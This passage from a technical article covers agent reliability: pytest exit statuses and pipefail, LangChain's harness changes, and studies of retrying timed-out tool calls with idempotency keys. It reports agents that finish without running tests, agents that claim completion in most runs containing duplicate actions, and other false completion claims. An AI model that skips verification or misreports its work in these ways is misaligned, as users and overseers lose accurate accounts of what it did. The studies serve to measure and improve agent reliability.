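An exit status can also belong to the wrong program, as in the pyflow runs where `tail` hid pytest's error. Bash has an option, `pipefail`, that exposes such failures, according to GNU's *Pipelines*. Suppose again that the folder `tests/ifds` doesn't exist:

```
pytest tests/ifds | tail -n 5
echo $?          # prints 0, from tail

set -o pipefail
pytest tests/ifds | tail -n 5
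echo $?          # prints 4, from pytest
```

Here `$?` is the exit status of the previous command. pytest returns 0 if the tests pass and 1 if some fail. It returns 4 for incorrect usage, which includes a path that doesn't exist, and 5 if the path exists but pytest finds no tests there. An agent that gets 4 should correct the path. If it gets 5, the path may be right, with a filter excluding every test.

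With `pipefail` on, the pipeline returns the status of the rightmost command that failed, or zero if they all succeeded. The option dates from 1998, and the group that maintains POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, has since accepted a proposal to add it to the standard. In *Add set -o pipefail*, Weeks recommends it for pipelines in which every command should return zero.

Some ordinary pipelines don't meet that condition:

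```
git log | head -n 5
```

`head` prints five lines and closes the pipe. If `git` is still writing, the operating system stops it with a signal, and Bash records its exit status as 141 (128 plus the signal's number, 13). With `pipefail` on, the whole command counts as a failure, although it printed the requested lines. In a project with a short history, `git` may finish writing before `head` closes the pipe, and the same command then succeeds.

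Searching the test output causes a different false failure. In `pytest | grep FAILED | tail -n 5`, `grep` returns 1 when it finds no matching line, so `pipefail` reports a failure even when every test has passed. If the test folder is missing, the result is also 1, because `pipefail` returns the rightmost nonzero status, and `grep`'s 1 comes after `pytest`'s 4.

For tests, it is simpler to avoid the pipe:

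```
pytest tests/ifds > test.log 2>&1
echo "exit status: $?"
tail -n 5 test.log
```

The first line saves the output, including error messages, to a file. The agent still reads only five lines, but it also gets pytest's own exit status and can open the file if it needs more. It should check how many tests ran, since pytest returns zero even if it runs only one of 400 tests and that test passes.

### LangChain's harness changes

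Some agents finish without running any tests. LangChain examined failed runs of its own coding agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that in the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread the code, decided that it looked fine and stopped (Trivedy, 2026, *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*).

LangChain kept the model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and changed the harness. The score rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, or about 12 more of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The team made these changes:

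- New instructions told the agent to plan, build, run tests and fix errors, and to compare the results with the task instead of with its own code.
- When the agent tried to finish, the harness stopped it once more with a reminder to check its work against the task.
- At the start, the harness gave the agent a map of the nearby folders and a list of available tools, such as Python installations.
- The prompt warned that automated tests would grade the work, so the agent should follow file paths exactly and consider unusual inputs.
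- The harness added warnings about the time remaining.
- After many edits to one file, the harness suggested reconsidering the approach.
- The model did more reasoning while planning and checking than while writing code.

Trivedy gives no separate score for the testing instructions or the final reminder, so we can't tell how much of the 13.7-point gain came from running tests. The level of reasoning also affected the score. The agent scored only 53.9% with the highest level throughout, because it often ran out of time. It scored 63.6% with the next level down and 66.5% with the mixture of levels that LangChain adopted. Trivedy doesn't say which level was used for the original 52.8%. If it was the highest, fewer timeouts could explain much of the improvement.

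LangChain also found the agent's weaknesses by studying runs on the same benchmark it then used for the final score. Trivedy warns against changes that suit only particular tasks, but reports no results on new tasks. In the experiment mentioned at the start, prompting agents to write more or fewer tests barely changed the results. That is another reason not to credit most of the 13.7 points to testing, although writing tests is different from running them.

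LangChain's final step is also only a reminder, so an agent can respond by rereading its code again without running a test. A stricter harness could search the log for a test command that came after the last edit and ran at least one test, and block the agent from finishing if there isn't one. Comparing agents with and without that rule, with everything else unchanged, would measure what the test run adds.

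### When a check can't settle what happened

An agent can check a change to a folder on its own disk by listing the folder straight afterward, but a request to another company's server is harder to check. Suppose an agent asks a hosting service to publish version 1.2 of a program, and the call times out. The request may have failed, it may have succeeded but the reply was lost, or it may still be in progress. Retrying could publish the release twice, and giving up could leave it unpublished.

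*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compares three ways an agent can respond. It can retry at once, check for the result and report a failure if it is missing, or check and retry only if it is missing. The last option works only if the check can show what happened.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this in 25,930 runs with simulated services such as billing, email and deployment. Leading models were told to do everything exactly once. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when the first request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was still in progress. In the second case, the agents looked for the result, found nothing and tried again, and then the original request also went through. Across the whole study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

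Li proves that careful checking alone can't ensure that an agent retries failed requests without also repeating delayed ones. A request to publish a release may have failed, or it may succeed an hour later. Until then, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that would retry within ten minutes of a failure would therefore also retry the delayed request and publish the release twice.

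The agent can escape this only if it knows how long a request can stay in progress after the timeout (Δ) and how far the service's listing can lag behind (λ):

```
safe waiting time after the timeout  =  Δ + λ
```

If requests finish within 90 seconds and the listing is at most 120 seconds behind, the agent should wait 210 seconds before relying on the listing, but few services publish such limits.

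An agent can avoid the wait by sending an idempotency key, a string included with the request. The service carries out only one request for each key, so the agent can safely repeat the call with the same key. When Li let every action accept a key, agents used one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the second.

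The key is another string that an agent has to copy exactly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models the valid key and, in some prompts, an invalid one as well. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the invalid one as a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the description was "Alternative key string". Every unsafe retry by Luna used the invalid key from the prompt rather than one it had made up. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. All three ran with reasoning switched off, so Luna might do better with it on.

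The harness can store the key and attach it to each attempt, so the model doesn't have to copy it. In Li's tests, agents with such a harness completed the task without duplicates in 99% of runs when every action accepted a key.

### What an agent needs to know before it retries

Liu and colleagues reduce the decision to a rule:

```
retry if   the original key still protects the same request
or if      in every case that fits the evidence, the first attempt
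           had no effect and can have none later
```

In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a program that makes this kind of decision for multi-step tasks. It uses the remaining goals, the results of earlier calls and a description of the service. The description includes whether keys work and when they expire, how far queries lag behind, how long requests can take, and which actions the agent can undo.

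The program keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence and removes those that a new result rules out. In the release example, without a key, the list looks like this:

| What happened to the first request | Listing now | Listing after 210 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| It failed | No release | No release |
| It succeeded, but the listing is behind | No release | Release |
| It is still in progress | No release | Release |

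At first, "no release" fits all three rows, so the program blocks a retry. After 210 seconds, "no release" fits only the first row, and the agent may try again. If the release has appeared, the job is done. If the service sets no time limit, the situation in the last row remains possible, and the program can hand the task to a person. The program blocks any action that would cause new harm in any remaining situation, however unlikely, and certifies a task as complete only when every remaining situation meets the goal.

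Zhu and colleagues tested two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 simulated cases each. Both versions of the test blocked unsafe actions. With only the evidence in the prompt, the models safely completed 9 of 58 runs. When the program also recommended the next action, they completed 30 (p = 0.0078). Their false claims of completion fell from 218 to 76, counting repeated claims within a run.

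The planning program didn't need a model to do this. On its own, it completed 28 of 37 cases. The 37 included those 29, so it must have completed at least 20 of them. Each model completed 15 with the program's advice, though it had only eight attempts per case to propose an action. A much simpler set of rules, which checked first and waited when necessary, also completed 28 of the 37. It took a fraction of a second in total to choose its actions, while the planning program took almost ten seconds.

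These results depend on information that an agent would rarely have. Zhu and colleagues gave the program a complete list of the ways each simulated service could behave, including possible delays. If a real service did something that wasn't on the list, the program could approve a harmful retry.

Agents can also be too reluctant to retry. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) examined requests that timed out without taking effect, so the agent needed to act again. Agents recovered correctly in 39 of 576 runs under the original task wording, and in all 576 after Retinraj clarified what counted as an effect and how to recover.
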